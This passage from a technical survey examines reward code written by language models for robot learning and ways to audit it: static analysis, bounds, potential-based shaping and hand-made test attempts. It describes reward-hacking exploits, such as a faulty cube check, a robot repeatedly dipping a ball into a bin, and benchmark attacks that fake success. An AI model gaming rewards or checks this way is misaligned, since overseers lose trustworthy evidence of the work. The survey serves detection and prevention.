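Xie and colleagues call their reward code interpretable, in contrast to reward models that are neural networks. Yet the people who gave feedback, who were the researchers themselves, saw only the videos and the learning curve, not the code. The researchers present this as an advantage because users need no programming skills. The feedback shows that people can correct a goal after training by watching the behavior it produces, but it doesn't test whether they could have noticed before training that the code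 didn't specify the robot's orientation. An audit of the program would require them to notice such omissions in advance.

### What has changed since 2023

Both of these systems need a person to describe the task, and both need a training run for every new reward program. Later work removes one requirement or the other. In OMNI-EPIC, Faldor and colleagues had a model invent the tasks too. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) replaced the task description with recordings of an expert. *InterEvolve* (Xu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) used a controller that can act on a new reward without further training.

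Vision-language models have also become a stronger alternative to reward code since 2023. Zhang and colleagues describe recent systems that use these models to estimate a robot's progress from images. One system asks the model whether the task is complete and uses the model's probability for the answer "true" as the reward. Such systems can work with an ordinary camera because they don't need access to a simulator's variables. However, their scores are harder to interpret as amounts of progress and often need rescaling or a threshold before an agent can train on them.

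### OMNI-EPIC: inventing tasks without end

OMNI-EPIC keeps an archive of tasks, each stored as a description in prose and a program that defines its environment. The archive records which tasks an agent has learned and which it has failed to learn, and it starts with three descriptions written by people. Each new task then goes through these steps:

1. The system picks a task from the archive at random and retrieves the most similar ones, up to five learned and five failed.
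2. Claude 3 Opus, a language model, reads these examples and proposes a new task in prose. The proposal states the success condition, the rewards and penalties, and what ends an attempt.
3. The same model translates the proposal into Python. The "reset" function places the robot and the objects, and "step" advances the physics, including any moving platforms or doors. The "reward" function returns a number, and "terminated" reports whether the attempt is over. A separate function, "get_success", reports whether the agent completed the task.
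4. If the code fails to run, the system returns the error message to the model. It allows five rounds of repair and then drops the task.
5. A second model, GPT-4o, compares the task with the 10 most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it adds nothing interesting. A task can qualify by being new, surprising, useful, fun to watch or suitably difficult.
6. An agent trains on the task, starting from the policy that learned the most similar earlier task.
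7. If the trained agent passes "get_success", the task enters the archive as learned. Otherwise the model gets one chance to revise the code, for instance by changing the reward or simplifying the world. If the agent fails again, the task enters the archive as failed.

The last step is reasonable for a system that is free to choose its own tasks, because it needs tasks of the right difficulty. It would be unacceptable in the playroom, where an owner who wants three balls in the bin has not agreed to change the goal to two.

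To test how varied the tasks would be, Faldor and colleagues first ran 200 iterations without training any agents, assuming that every task had been learned. Although the three starting tasks contained no moving objects, the system later produced tasks involving moving platforms, buttons and levers, football with moving obstacles, and deliveries to containers. Removing either the archive or the interest requirement made the tasks significantly less varied.

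They then did five shorter runs with training, using a simulated robot that could drive, turn and jump. In the run they describe in most detail, the agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the filter rejected 1 as uninteresting. When the researchers withheld the archive's failed examples from the model, it proposed tasks like those that had already failed, and agents learned only 7 tasks. Reusing earlier policies, instead of training every policy from scratch, raised the median success rate over 25 tasks from 36.8% to 63.2%.

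"Learned" here means that the agent passed a check written by the same model that wrote its reward. To test these checks, the researchers showed 50 people task descriptions and videos of the robot, and asked whether it had succeeded. The raters agreed with the checks 72.7% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the robot passed the checks. In the run above, for example, a rater who answered "success" for all 22 trained tasks would have agreed with the check on 16 of them, or 72.7%. The figure also doesn't show how many of the disagreements were failures that the checks had counted as successes, or the reverse.

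The published code contains some clearly faulty checks. In one task, the robot must push a cube into a target zone. The program computes "cube_distance_to_target_zone" with a function that measures the robot's distance to the zone, not the cube's, so the robot can pass by driving into the zone and leaving the cube behind. The reward contains the same mistake, so training encourages this behaviour. Another program from the same run, for nearly the same goal, measures the correct distance.

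In a second task, the robot must climb onto a box and jump from there onto a wall. The check passes if the robot touches any part of the wall, including its side.

A third task, from the run without training, is close to the playroom example. The robot has to clear bricks, metal and wood from a construction site into three bins. The program counts a piece as picked up once the robot touches it, and as placed once it then touches the right bin, even if it bounces off. The bins are solid blocks, so nothing can go inside them. The robot has no gripper, and the model was instructed to avoid tasks that involve picking things up. An agent attempting the task might have exposed these problems, but no agent tried it in that run.

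The cube task also shows that a separate success check does not always protect against reward hacking. One model wrote both the reward and the check using the same faulty helper, so the check cannot reveal the error in the reward. A later section covers benchmarks that test generated checks more systematically.

The researchers give interpretability as one reason for storing tasks as prose and code. Their study did not test it, since the raters saw descriptions and videos but no programs. But a reader can find all three faults in these examples just by reading the published text. This supports auditing code, though the auditor has to check the function that computes the distance and not rely on the variable names.

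In 2024, the researchers rejected vision-language judges as too inaccurate. These judges had received the task description, the environment code, and one snapshot per second of an attempt. The researchers expected such judges to improve, and they named goals poorly suited to code, such as building a castle or arranging boxes to resemble an elephant.

The argument from Python's Turing completeness assumes that the model is free to write any program, including a new simulator. But the tested system wrote programs for a single physics simulator, PyBullet, and could produce only what PyBullet supports. The argument also covers only what a program can define, not whether a model will write the right program or an agent will learn the task.

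### GRACE: recovering a reward from demonstrations

An owner may find it easier to demonstrate a goal than to describe it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from recordings of an expert, usually as a neural network that nobody can read. Sapora and colleagues had a language model infer the reward as Python code instead, with no description of the task and no true reward to check against.

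The model receives states from expert recordings and from the recordings of an agent that acts at random. It writes a set of reward programs that should give high values to the expert's states and low values to the rest. Their fitness is

f(r) = E_expert[log D(s)] + E_other[log(1 − D(s))], where D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a|s))

The two terms are averages over the expert's states and over all other states, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. A program scores well when D is close to 1 for the expert and close to 0 otherwise. The system repeatedly selects programs, favouring those with higher fitness, and shows the model their code and states they scored badly. The model rewrites the programs, and the system keeps the best versions. An agent can then train on the best program, and the system adds recordings of the agent to the non-expert examples.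 If the agent has found a way to earn reward without behaving like the expert, the next round of revision can use these recordings to correct the program.

In BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows simple instructions, a language model needed only eight expert recordings per task to write reward programs with perfect accuracy on all 20 tasks. The programs gave every successful final state a higher value than every other state on recordings the model had not used. Agents trained on a single reward program for many tasks reached 92% success, close to the 95% of agents trained on the true reward. An older neural-network method reached 31% with 2,000 recordings per task.

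A reward with perfect accuracy on the recordings did not always train agents well. On one task, opening a matching door, agents reached 35% success with the recovered reward and 79% with the true one. For some other tasks, the researchers had the language model reshape the reward to rise steadily along the expert's path, which greatly improved learning. The method also worked less well when the state consisted of many numbers. On a simulated humanoid, it scored about 5,800 to 5,900, while the older method scored about 6,500 with 200 recordings.

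A reward recovered from examples can also reward something that merely accompanies success. If the expert in every playroom recording fills the bin and then parks the robot by the door, a program that rewards parking by the door would separate these recordings from random behaviour just as well as one that rewards balls in the bin. One of the experiments raises a similar concern. For tasks in a phone's clock application, the researchers took their negative recordings from other applications, so a program could reject all of them just by recognising that the clock was not open. The model could also treat unfinished states from the expert's own recordings as negative, which made the test somewhat harder.

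Code has an advantage over a neural network in such cases, because a reader can see whether the program refers to the balls or to the door. Sapora and colleagues describe their programs as interpretable and verifiable on this basis. Their evidence is about how the code is organised, not how well people understand it. When one program had to cover many tasks, the model created many new functions at first, but after about 10 generations it mostly reused existing ones, such as a function that finds the agent's position. Reuse can shorten an audit, since a reviewer needs to check a shared function only once, but an error in that function would affect every task that calls it.

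### InterEvolve: stages that a model can edit separately

InterEvolve writes rewards for a humanoid robot that pushes, carries, tips and kicks boxes. Each program has a list of stages and a set of numerical constants. Each stage has its own reward code and a completion condition that determines when the robot moves to the next stage. The language model can therefore change one stage without changing the others, and a separate numerical optimiser adjusts the constants.

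One finished program makes the robot place a box on a table and let go. The first stage rewards lifting the box while a hand touches it and moving it towards the target, with a small penalty for speed. The touch condition is there because, according to notes the system keeps for later tasks, rewarding height alone would favour states in which the box is flying through the air. The first stage ends when the box is about 20 cm from the target. The second stage rewards keeping hands off the box and keeping both the box and the robot still.

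InterEvolve's programs may read only features from a list declared in advance, such as the box's height or the distance from the hand to the box, and a validator rejects any program that reads anything else. This restriction brings InterEvolve closer to the restricted languages of the previous section, though it uses Python syntax.

The program above is easy to follow, but it doesn't fully state the goal, because it neither mentions the table nor tests whether the box ends up there. A separate verifier checks conditions such as the box's final position and whether the hands are clear of it. For tasks stated in ordinary language, a program that uses a language model creates the verifier once, from the request and a description of the scene. The verifier then stays fixed, so the model that revises the reward cannot make the task easier by changing the test. An auditor should start with the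 verifier, because a mistake there would misdirect the whole search.

The search takes less compute than Eureka's because it doesn't train a new controller for each candidate reward. The robot's controller is a network that takes a vector z as an extra input, and different vectors produce different behaviours. To turn a reward into a vector, the system runs the reward code on a fixed set of recorded states, then combines the states' encodings B(s), weighting each state in proportion to r(s)·exp(β·r(s)), where r(s) is its reward. A larger β concentrates the weight on the states with the highest reward. A full search for one kind of task took 2.1 hours on one graphics processor.

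Xu and colleagues compared programs on eight kinds of task, counting an attempt as successful only if it met every condition in the verifier:

| Reward program | Constants tuned | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | No | 8.0% |
| Written by a person | Yes | 18.0% |
| Model's first draft | No | 32.2% |
| Model's first draft | Yes | 34.6% |
| Model's program after four rounds of revision | Yes | 86.5% |

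Most of the improvement came from revising the program's structure after seeing how attempts failed. The human-written programs had only their constants tuned, so the table does not show how a person would have done with the same feedback.

The researchers describe the robot's skills as "inspectable, reusable programs", and their experiments support part of this. When the model had to rewrite the whole program in each round instead of repairing it, success fell to 68.9%. Limiting programs to one stage reduced it to 44.7%. Separate stages therefore help a language model revise a goal. Programs developed with one large box had average success rates of only 36% to 59% on three other boxes, but these rose to between 79% and 89% after the researchers adapted the programs by hand. Experts who know the system can evidently improve its programs by editing them, but the researchers did not ask anyone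 else to read one or find a fault in it.

Even a reader who understands a program fully cannot predict from it alone what the robot will do. On a task that allowed the robot to move a box only with its feet, the researchers kept the program unchanged and varied β. The success rate was 0% with β at 0, 59.4% at 10 and 28.1% at 30. Success also fell from 65.6% to 14.1% when the bank grew from 100,000 states to 200,000.

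## Checking goal code without running it

An auditor can establish a good deal about a robot's goal program before any training starts, though not how the robot will behave. Static analysis examines a program's text and structure without running it. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025) contrasts it with testing, which can reveal errors but generally cannot show that there are none. A static analysis can cover every possible execution, which for a goal program means every trajectory, including those nobody thought to try.

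Static checks range in strength from confirming only that the text is a valid program to deciding exactly whether two goals ever give different rewards. The strongest checks work only for languages simpler than Python.

### Parsing and types

A program parses if its text follows the programming language's grammar. A type checker then works out what kind of value each expression produces, such as a number or a list, and rejects operations that do not fit those kinds, such as adding a ball's name to its height.

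Ordinary Python reports a type error only when the faulty line runs, but much generated reward code has to pass a stricter check. In Eureka's prompt, Ma and colleagues tell the model that its function must be compatible with TorchScript. *Text2Touch* (2025), which applies Eureka's method to a robot hand with touch sensors, keeps this requirement. PyTorch's *TorchScript Language Reference* defines TorchScript as a statically typed subset of Python that excludes any feature not listed in the manual. The playroom draft would not compile because it declares no types for `previous` and `state`. TorchScript therefore treats both as tensors (arrays of numbers), which have no `gripper_holds`.

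TorchScript is meant to represent neural networks, and any help it gives an auditor is a side effect. That help may also be temporary, since PyTorch's *TorchScript* page now marks the language as deprecated and recommends torch.export instead.

Type checking catches coding errors but not mistakes about the goal. In Eureka's printed example, one penalty shrinks as the object spins faster. It passes a type check because it is a number whether it grows or shrinks.

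### Permitted operations

An allowlist names the operations a program may use. A checker goes through the program's abstract syntax tree, the nested structure a parser builds from the text, and rejects the program if it finds anything else. A goal program needs only arithmetic, comparisons, "and", "or" and "not", a few functions such as `abs` and `min`, and loops over fixed lists. If the list also forbids changing variables outside the function, a program that passes cannot open files, call a language model, draw random numbers or keep hidden records, so it always gives the same verdict on the same recorded trajectory.

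Many systems enforce a similar rule while the program runs. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) run generated reward functions in a sandbox that removes most of Python's built-in functions and leaves basics such as `math`, `abs`, `min`, `max` and `len`. They also test each function on dummy inputs and give the model up to three more attempts if the function fails. A syntax tree check can find a forbidden call before the program runs, but a sandbox stops the call only when the program reaches it, which could be deep into training if the call is in a rarely used branch.

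The reverse approach is to list what a program may not use. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for users of the program-writing system AlphaEvolve, recommends searching the syntax tree for `sys`, `os`, `eval`, `exec`, `getattr` and a few others. `getattr` is listed because it looks up a variable by a name that the program can build while running, so the code may not show which variable it reads. Such a list protects only against tricks its author knew of. Omissions from an allowlist are safer because they cause some harmless programs to be rejected.

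Similar tools exist for the software around language-model agents. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes analyses of what an agent's tools can change and where its data can flow, and adds one that detects loops that repeat costly actions without an effective limit. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes verifiers for training language models. Each new verifier must pass a code analysis and a trial run before it enters the system's library.

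### Variables and units

A goal cannot depend on anything its program does not read. The playroom draft reads the positions of the balls and the bin, and whether the gripper holds each ball. It does not read the bin's orientation, so a bin on its side scores the same as an upright one at the same position. A tool can automatically list the variables a program reads, and the list takes far less time to read than the code.

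In *MLREF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a language model build rewards in a form that suits this check. Each reward is a weighted sum of named modules, and each module comes with the names and types of its inputs and a description of its purpose. Before writing any modules, the model extracts the available variables from the simulator's code, which helps it avoid variables that do not exist. A separate tool could also reject any module that reads an undeclared input.

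A list of the variables a program reads can mislead, because the program may never use some of them. A data-flow analysis is more useful because it shows whether one value can affect another. It would have exposed the faulty OMNI-EPIC program for a task where a robot must push a cube into a target zone. The variable name includes the word "cube", but the verdict depends on the robot's position, not the cube's.

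A type checker cannot distinguish a length in metres from one in centimetres, because both are just numbers. If the playroom simulator reported centimetres instead of metres, the test `abs(x) < 0.2` would accept only balls within 2 mm of the bin's centre line. Someone has to declare the unit of each variable and constant before a tool can reject code that compares metres with centimetres, or adds a distance to a speed, without converting them. A unit check would not have caught the cube fault, because both distances are in metres.

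### Bounds on each reward term

Interval analysis, a standard technique in Møller and Schwartzbach's textbook, replaces each quantity in a program with the range from its lowest to its highest possible value, then applies the program's operations to these ranges. In the playroom draft, `in_bin` is true or false, which Python counts as 1 or 0. The number of balls that enter the bin in one step is therefore between 0 and 3, and the holding term is between 0 and 0.1. The total reward is at most 3.1 per step, or 620 over 200 steps.

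That bound is true but loose, because it allows every ball to enter the bin at every step. An analysis that also relates each state to the previous one can use the fact that a ball must leave the bin before entering again. Each ball then enters at most 100 times, so the bound falls to 300 for entries plus 20 for holding.

This simple calculation shows a fault in the draft. The owner wants three balls in the bin, which is worth 3, but the holding bonus, meant only as a hint, can reach 20. The table compares three ways of using an attempt, without discounting.

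| Behaviour over 200 steps | Reward for entering | Reward for holding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry each ball to the bin in ten steps and release it | 3 | 30 × 0.1 = 3 | 6 |
| Hold one ball throughout | 0 | up to 200 × 0.1 = 20 | up to 20 |
| Hold one ball throughout and dip it into the bin every ten steps | up to 20 | up to 20 | up to 40 |

The last row is possible because `in_bin` never tests whether the gripper has let go.

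Wang and colleagues' prompt specifies bonuses between 0.01 and 0.5, given once rather than continuously. The draft's bonus of 0.1 is within that range, but the program gives it at every step, which causes the problem. A limit on the size of a bonus is therefore of little use until someone multiplies it by the number of times the program can give the bonus.

Reducing the bonus only partly fixes the problem. With a bonus of h per step, the robot that puts the balls away earns 3 + 30h and the one that holds a single ball earns 200h, so holding earns more whenever h exceeds 3/170, or about 0.018. At h = 0.01, tidying earns 3.3 and holding earns 2. But a robot that bins two balls, carries the third until the final step and then bins it earns almost 5, so the program still rewards delay.

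A penalty, by contrast, should exceed anything the agent could gain by incurring it. Google Cloud warns that an optimiser may otherwise score higher by ignoring a constraint and taking the penalty, and advises raising the penalty substantially. Bounds on the rest of the reward show how large the penalty must be. If the rest of the playroom reward always lies between 0 and 3, a penalty above 3 for tipping the bin ensures that every attempt in which the bin tips scores below every attempt in which it stays upright. A policy with a small risk of tipping the bin can still score higher on average than one with no risk.

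### Unreachable branches and exact tests

A branch of a program is unreachable if no input can satisfy its condition. In a goal program, this usually means that the agent can never receive a reward written there. If the model had swapped two numbers and written `0.3 < z < 0`, the playroom program would parse and pass every type check, but the agent would never receive the reward for getting a ball into the bin. Interval analysis would find the fault, since no number is both above 0.3 and below 0.

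Because reward machines are finite, a tool can get exact answers about them rather than just ranges. An emptiness test checks whether any sequence of labels leads to success. It marks every state it can reach in one step from the start state, then repeats this from each newly marked state until it finds no new ones. If no success state is marked, the goal is impossible. Otherwise, the path to a marked success state gives the owner an example of success to inspect.

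Such examples can be surprising. Suppose one family member requires ball 2 to stay out of the bin until ball 1 goes in, another requires ball 1 to stay out until ball 2 goes in, and both want the balls binned. The test finds a solution to these seemingly contradictory rules in which both balls land at the same step. Running the same test on the negation of a goal shows whether the goal accepts everything. Formal software specifications can also accept everything, and *SpecRL* (2026), a system that trains a model to write them, gives no reward for empty ones such as "ensures true".

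An equivalence test checks whether two machines ever give different rewards. It starts from the pair of start states, feeds every possible label to both machines, compares their rewards, and repeats this for each new pair of states reached. For example, the test can compare the four-state playroom machine that tracks the most balls ever in the bin at once with the machine whose reward is the change in the current number. With at most 4 × 4 pairs of states and 8 labels, this takes at most 128 comparisons. The test soon finds that if one ball goes in and comes out again, the first machine gives a total reward of 1 and the second gives 0. An owner who sees that sequence can decide which result they want without studying either machine's table.

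### Shaping that preserves the best policy

The holding bonus fails because a robot can collect it indefinitely. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes an early case where researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer writes a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state and should be higher in more promising ones. For a move from state s to state s′, the extra reward is

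F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. Training multiplies a reward that arrives t steps later by γᵗ, so γ = 1 means no discounting. Over three steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so over N steps the sum telescopes to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). Actions can't change Φ(s₀), the potential of the starting state. If γᴺΦ(s_N) vanishes, shaping therefore changes the total of every attempt from that state by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same. This also holds for average totals when outcomes are random, which SPECTRL's shaping could not guarantee.

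The best policy stays the same under these conditions:

- Φ depends only on the state, which may include a memory of earlier events.
- The shaping term uses the same γ as the training objective.
- In a run without end, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, so γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to nothing.
- In an attempt that ends, the program treats Φ as zero in the final state.
- If γ is 1 and there is no time limit, every policy must eventually reach a state that ends the attempt.

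Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows what happens when the final potential is not zero. In one example, an agent can end an attempt in either of two states. The first earns 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the second earns 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, entering the first is worth 1,000γ and entering the second is worth 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the state that earns 0 for any γ above 10/99. Grześ adds that a state in which a time limit cuts off the attempt also counts as final. If the final potential were not set to zero, the discounted return of a playroom attempt that stopped after 200 steps with γ = 0.99 would still include 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, of its last potential.

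To repair the playroom draft, let Φ be 0.1 when the gripper holds a ball and 0 otherwise, with γ = 1. The robot now gets +0.1 for picking up a ball, nothing for continuing to hold it and −0.1 for letting go. If it is still holding a ball at step 200, it loses the 0.1. Holding a ball throughout therefore earns nothing overall, while tidying earns 3. But shaping preserves the best policy for the underlying reward even when that reward is faulty, so the robot can still earn +1 each time it dips the same ball into the bin.

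The final potential also distinguishes shaping from a goal. The machine that gives reward for each change in the number of balls in the bin has the form of F, with that number as Φ and γ = 1. Its total reward is the number of balls in the bin at the end, which is the goal. Setting the final potential to zero would cancel the goal along with the loophole.

For an audit, the most valuable feature of the guarantee is that it holds in every environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) states explicitly that the best policies stay the same whatever rules govern how the world responds to actions. A reviewer can therefore confirm the guarantee by reading the program. This is easiest if the language model writes only Φ, while a few fixed lines of code compute F and set the final potential to zero. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) takes Φ from a vision-language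 model, and the guarantee holds even if the model's judgement is wrong.

Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other form of shaping is sure to preserve the best policy. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that for any other bonus, there is some environment in which an agent can exploit it. That environment need not be the owner's playroom, so a bonus of a different form deserves a closer look but is not necessarily a fault. Wang and colleagues note that one-time bonuses, such as 0.2 for first picking up a key, come close to the safe form if the state records which milestones the agent has passed. Bonuses given at every step do not, and they can make a longer attempt earn more reward than a finished one.

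Shaping rewards with a potential Φ can preserve the best policy without ensuring that the agent learns it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), which derives Φ from a language model's feedback, notes that a bad Φ can slow learning without limit. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured the effect in small grid worlds where an agent with a limited view had to cross a line of lava through a single gap. A potential based on the shortest walkable path sped up learning. A potential based on straight-line distance had no clear benefit and more than doubled the number of times the agent entered the lava early in training.

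The rule about final states explains why lava became attractive. The potentials rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, so any step that ended the attempt raised the potential to zero. Halfway along, stepping into lava earned a shaping reward of about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about +0.12. Both routes receive the same total shaping over a whole attempt, but an untrained agent has not yet learned that. The researchers also tried a bonus that rewarded progress and never penalized moving back, but no agent learned the task in 20 runs.

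Discounting can also mislead an auditor who only adds up the terms. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), steps around a cycle can each earn a positive shaping reward. If Φ is −1 everywhere and γ is 0.99, a robot that does nothing gets +0.01 per step, which looks like a small bonus for staying still. The discounted total, including the final step, is still exactly 1 for every policy, so an auditor would be wrong to flag this as an incentive to do nothing.

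### What Rice's theorem rules out

The bounds for the playroom draft were easy to find because the program is a short piece of arithmetic. No tool can do the same for every Python program. Rice's theorem (1953) concerns properties of what a program computes, rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program in a Turing-complete language, whether that program has it.

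No tool can always decide whether a reward function stays within a given bound. For any program P, we can write a reward function that runs P and then returns 1,000. The statement "this reward never exceeds 3" is true exactly when P never finishes. A tool that could always decide such statements could therefore decide whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1937.

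A reward function has to finish at every step, but Møller and Schwartzbach show that even for programs that always finish, no procedure can decide in every case whether a program can reach a failure state. They also give a difficult case without any loops, a program that tests whether the cubes of three whole numbers add up to 42. Whether any input could pass that test was an open problem from 1954 until 2019, when a search that took more than a million hours of computing found one. Until then, a reward term that depended on such a test might have looked unreachable.

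The theorem leaves a good deal of room:

- It does not prevent a proof about a particular program. The playroom draft has a bound of 320 whatever is true of programs in general.
- It does not apply to properties of the text. Whether a program contains `eval` or a `while` loop is always decidable, and so allowlists work.
- It allows conservative analyses, which answer either "yes, definitely" or "maybe". An auditor can accept only programs that get a "yes" and send the rest back to the language model for a simpler version.
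- It does not cover languages that are too limited to express every computation, such as reward machines.

The third option suits generated goals especially well. An owner can reject a reward function that a tool cannot analyze and easily get a new draft, whereas a compiler has to handle whatever programmers write. Stating the property in advance also helps. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, distinguishes finding true statements about a program from checking a statement that someone supplies. It proves a version of Rice's theorem for both tasks, but the second is easier, so checking that the total never exceeds 3 is easier than finding the highest total.

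A restricted language largely removes this limit. Reward machines are restricted enough that tests for emptiness and equivalence always finish. TorchScript is not, because it still has `while` loops and lists that can grow. Even with reward machines, the tests can take too long, because a temporal logic formula may turn into an exponentially larger automaton. Languages that store real numbers or unbounded counts, such as SPECTRL with its registers, can express goals that a finite machine cannot, but tests on them are less certain to finish.

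### Where the labelling function takes over

A proof about a reward machine concerns sequences of labels. It can show that the playroom machine never gives more than 3 in reward for any sequence of labels, but not that in_bin(ball 1) is true when ball 1 is in the bin.

The draft's `in_bin` accepts heights up to 0.3 metres above the bin's position, which a comment describes as the centre of its floor. Suppose the comment is wrong and the simulator reports the centre of the whole bin, 15 cm higher. The accepted heights then run from 15 cm to 45 cm above the floor, while the rim is at 30 cm. A ball that the robot holds 10 cm above the rim counts as in the bin, and a small ball lying on the bottom does not. The code is unchanged, so it still parses, uses the right units, stays within the same bounds and passes every test on the machine.

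A tool could find this fault if someone gave it a description of the bin, including its height and the point from which the simulator measures, and the rule that no accepted ball may be above the rim. Checking one box against another is simple arithmetic. But the description, like the comment, could be wrong, and any error in it would carry over into the proof.

When the labelling function is a trained classifier or a vision-language model, there is no box to compare. An analysis can establish only that the output is either true or false, or that it is a number between 0 and 1. The agent may also be able to influence what the labelling function sees. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a cleaning robot that takes an office to be clean because it has closed its eyes. Similarly, a playroom robot rewarded when its camera shows no balls on the floor could earn the reward by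 facing the wall.

Reward machines and temporal logic do not reduce this limit, but they make clear where it applies. Every question about the physical world is left to a named predicate, and an auditor can review these predicates one at a time.

### The world is missing from the reward text

The best behaviour under a reward depends on what the environment allows, which the reward program does not describe. In the table above, holding one ball earned up to 20 because of the holding bonus, while tidying earned 6. Suppose that the gripper overheats and drops whatever it holds after ten steps, and that picking up a ball takes 40 steps. A robot that only picks up balls can then do so four times in 200 steps, for a total of 4. A robot that tidies needs 150 steps for all three balls and still earns 6, so tidying now earns more than holding under the same code.

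Exact tests also miss goals that are logically consistent but impossible in the scene. If the bin has room for only two balls, the playroom machine still contains a path to its final state, so the emptiness test will classify the goal as possible. OMNI-EPIC's construction-site task had this problem because its bins were solid blocks.

Analysis can go further if the world is also written as a program. In *Highly Incremental*, Schröer and Katoen (2026) add a reward statement to a small language for programs that make random choices, and prove facts about the expected total reward. In their first example, a web server repeats a database call until it succeeds. Each call takes one second and succeeds half the time, so the expected total is 2 seconds. Adding a cache adds half a second at the start and raises the chance of success to two thirds. The expected total is still 2 seconds, but the variance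 falls from 2 to 3/4. If the database call were a robot's attempt to grasp a ball, the same proof would give the expected number of attempts.

Such a result is only as good as the description of the world it depends on. It also needs a description of the agent's behaviour, which doesn't exist before training. A restricted goal language solves neither problem, because it restricts the goal without making the world any simpler.

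### The owner's intention

A goal program can have none of the faults discussed so far and still specify the wrong goal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as a relation between two rewards, the proxy the agent receives and the true reward its owner cares about. The proxy is unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. The program contains only the proxy, so analyzing its text cannot show that the proxy is unhackable.

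Their main result is also a reason not to assume that a nearly correct proxy is safe. Across all policies, including those that act partly at random, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant and so favours no behaviour over another. For practically any goal program that differs from what its owner wants by more than a change of scale, some change in behaviour would improve the score and make the real outcome worse. The result does not show whether an agent would ever discover that change.

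A tool can compare a program with another statement of the same goal, for example by comparing a reward with a separate success check, or by testing whether machines that two people wrote independently are equivalent. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence because both may contain the same mistake, as the reward and success check did in the cube task.

A tool can make omissions easier to notice. The list of variables shows that the playroom program doesn't refer to the lamp, but only the owner knows whether the lamp matters.

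## Testing goal code on known successes and failures

An owner who never thought to mention the lamp may still recognise a bad attempt on seeing one, so people can test a goal program before any agent trains on it. The tester collects a few attempts, decides the correct verdict for each, runs the program on them and compares its verdicts with the expected ones. The attempts can come from a person steering the robot in the simulator, a script or edited recordings, because the program reads only the states.

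A good collection has a reference success, which achieves the goal in the expected way, and valid alternatives, which achieve it in other ways. It also has near misses, which fail in one respect, and cheats designed to score well without doing the task. A success check should pass all the successes and fail everything else. A reward function should give every success a higher total than every failure. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) calls such a reward "order-preserving" and checks generated reward code for this property to avoid training an agent on every version.

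### Seven attempts in the playroom

Without its holding bonus, the playroom draft's only reward is +1 each time a ball enters the bin. The table shows the total rewards from this version and a repaired program for seven attempts of 200 steps each.

| Attempt | Should count as | Draft | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry each ball to the bin and release it (reference) | Success | 3 | 3 |
| Throw each ball into the bin | Success | 3 | 3 |
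| Move the bin to each ball in turn and drop the ball in | Success | 3 | 3 |
| Bin two balls and leave the third on the floor | Failure | 2 | 2 |
| Bin all three, but one bounces out and stays out | Failure | 3 | 2 |
| Bin two and hold the third inside the bin without letting go | Failure | 3 | 2 |
| Drop one ball in at step 8, then lift it out and drop it back every 8 steps | Failure | 25 | 1 |

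The draft gives the last attempt 25, since 200 ÷ 8 = 25, while honest play earns 3. It also gives two near misses the same total as a success. Of the 12 possible pairs of one success and one failure, the draft orders 3 correctly, ties 6 and reverses 3.

The repaired program uses the reward-machine rule from earlier, which rewards each change in the number of balls in the bin, and it no longer counts a ball in the gripper:

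```python
def in_bin(ball, state):
    x, y, z = state.position[ball] - state.position["bin"]
    inside = abs(x) < 0.2 and abs(y) < 0.2 and 0 < z < 0.3
    return inside and not state.gripper_holds[ball]

def reward(previous, state):
    before = sum(in_bin(b, previous) for b in BALLS)
    now = sum(in_bin(b, state) for b in BALLS)
    return now - before
```

The loop now earns only 1, for the ball in the bin at step 200. All 12 pairs are in the right order. The whole test takes 1,400 calls to a short function and no training.

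The test needs to compare attempts with each other. *LARG, Language-based Automatic Reward and Goal Generation* (2023) describes an early system whose language model could write a test for its own reward function before training. The prompt for this test asked only for cases where the reward should be positive or negative. The draft would pass such a test, because 3 and 25 are both positive.

### How well language models write success checks

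The seven attempts came from someone who understood the playroom, but a language model that writes a goal often has to invent the tests as well. Yin and colleagues tested this in October 2026. In VerifierBench, a model receives the same instruction and environment as an agent solving the task, and writes a success check. It can try the check on solutions it makes up, but it never sees the benchmark's 4,993 test cases, which include 222 reference solutions, 1,344 valid variants, 2,629 ordinary errors and 798 attacks, such as solutions that fake a sign of success.

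The 222 tasks come from six existing benchmarks for language-model agents. The table gives averages over the 19 models that Yin and colleagues tested.

| Kind of task | What the check examines | Tasks | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected |
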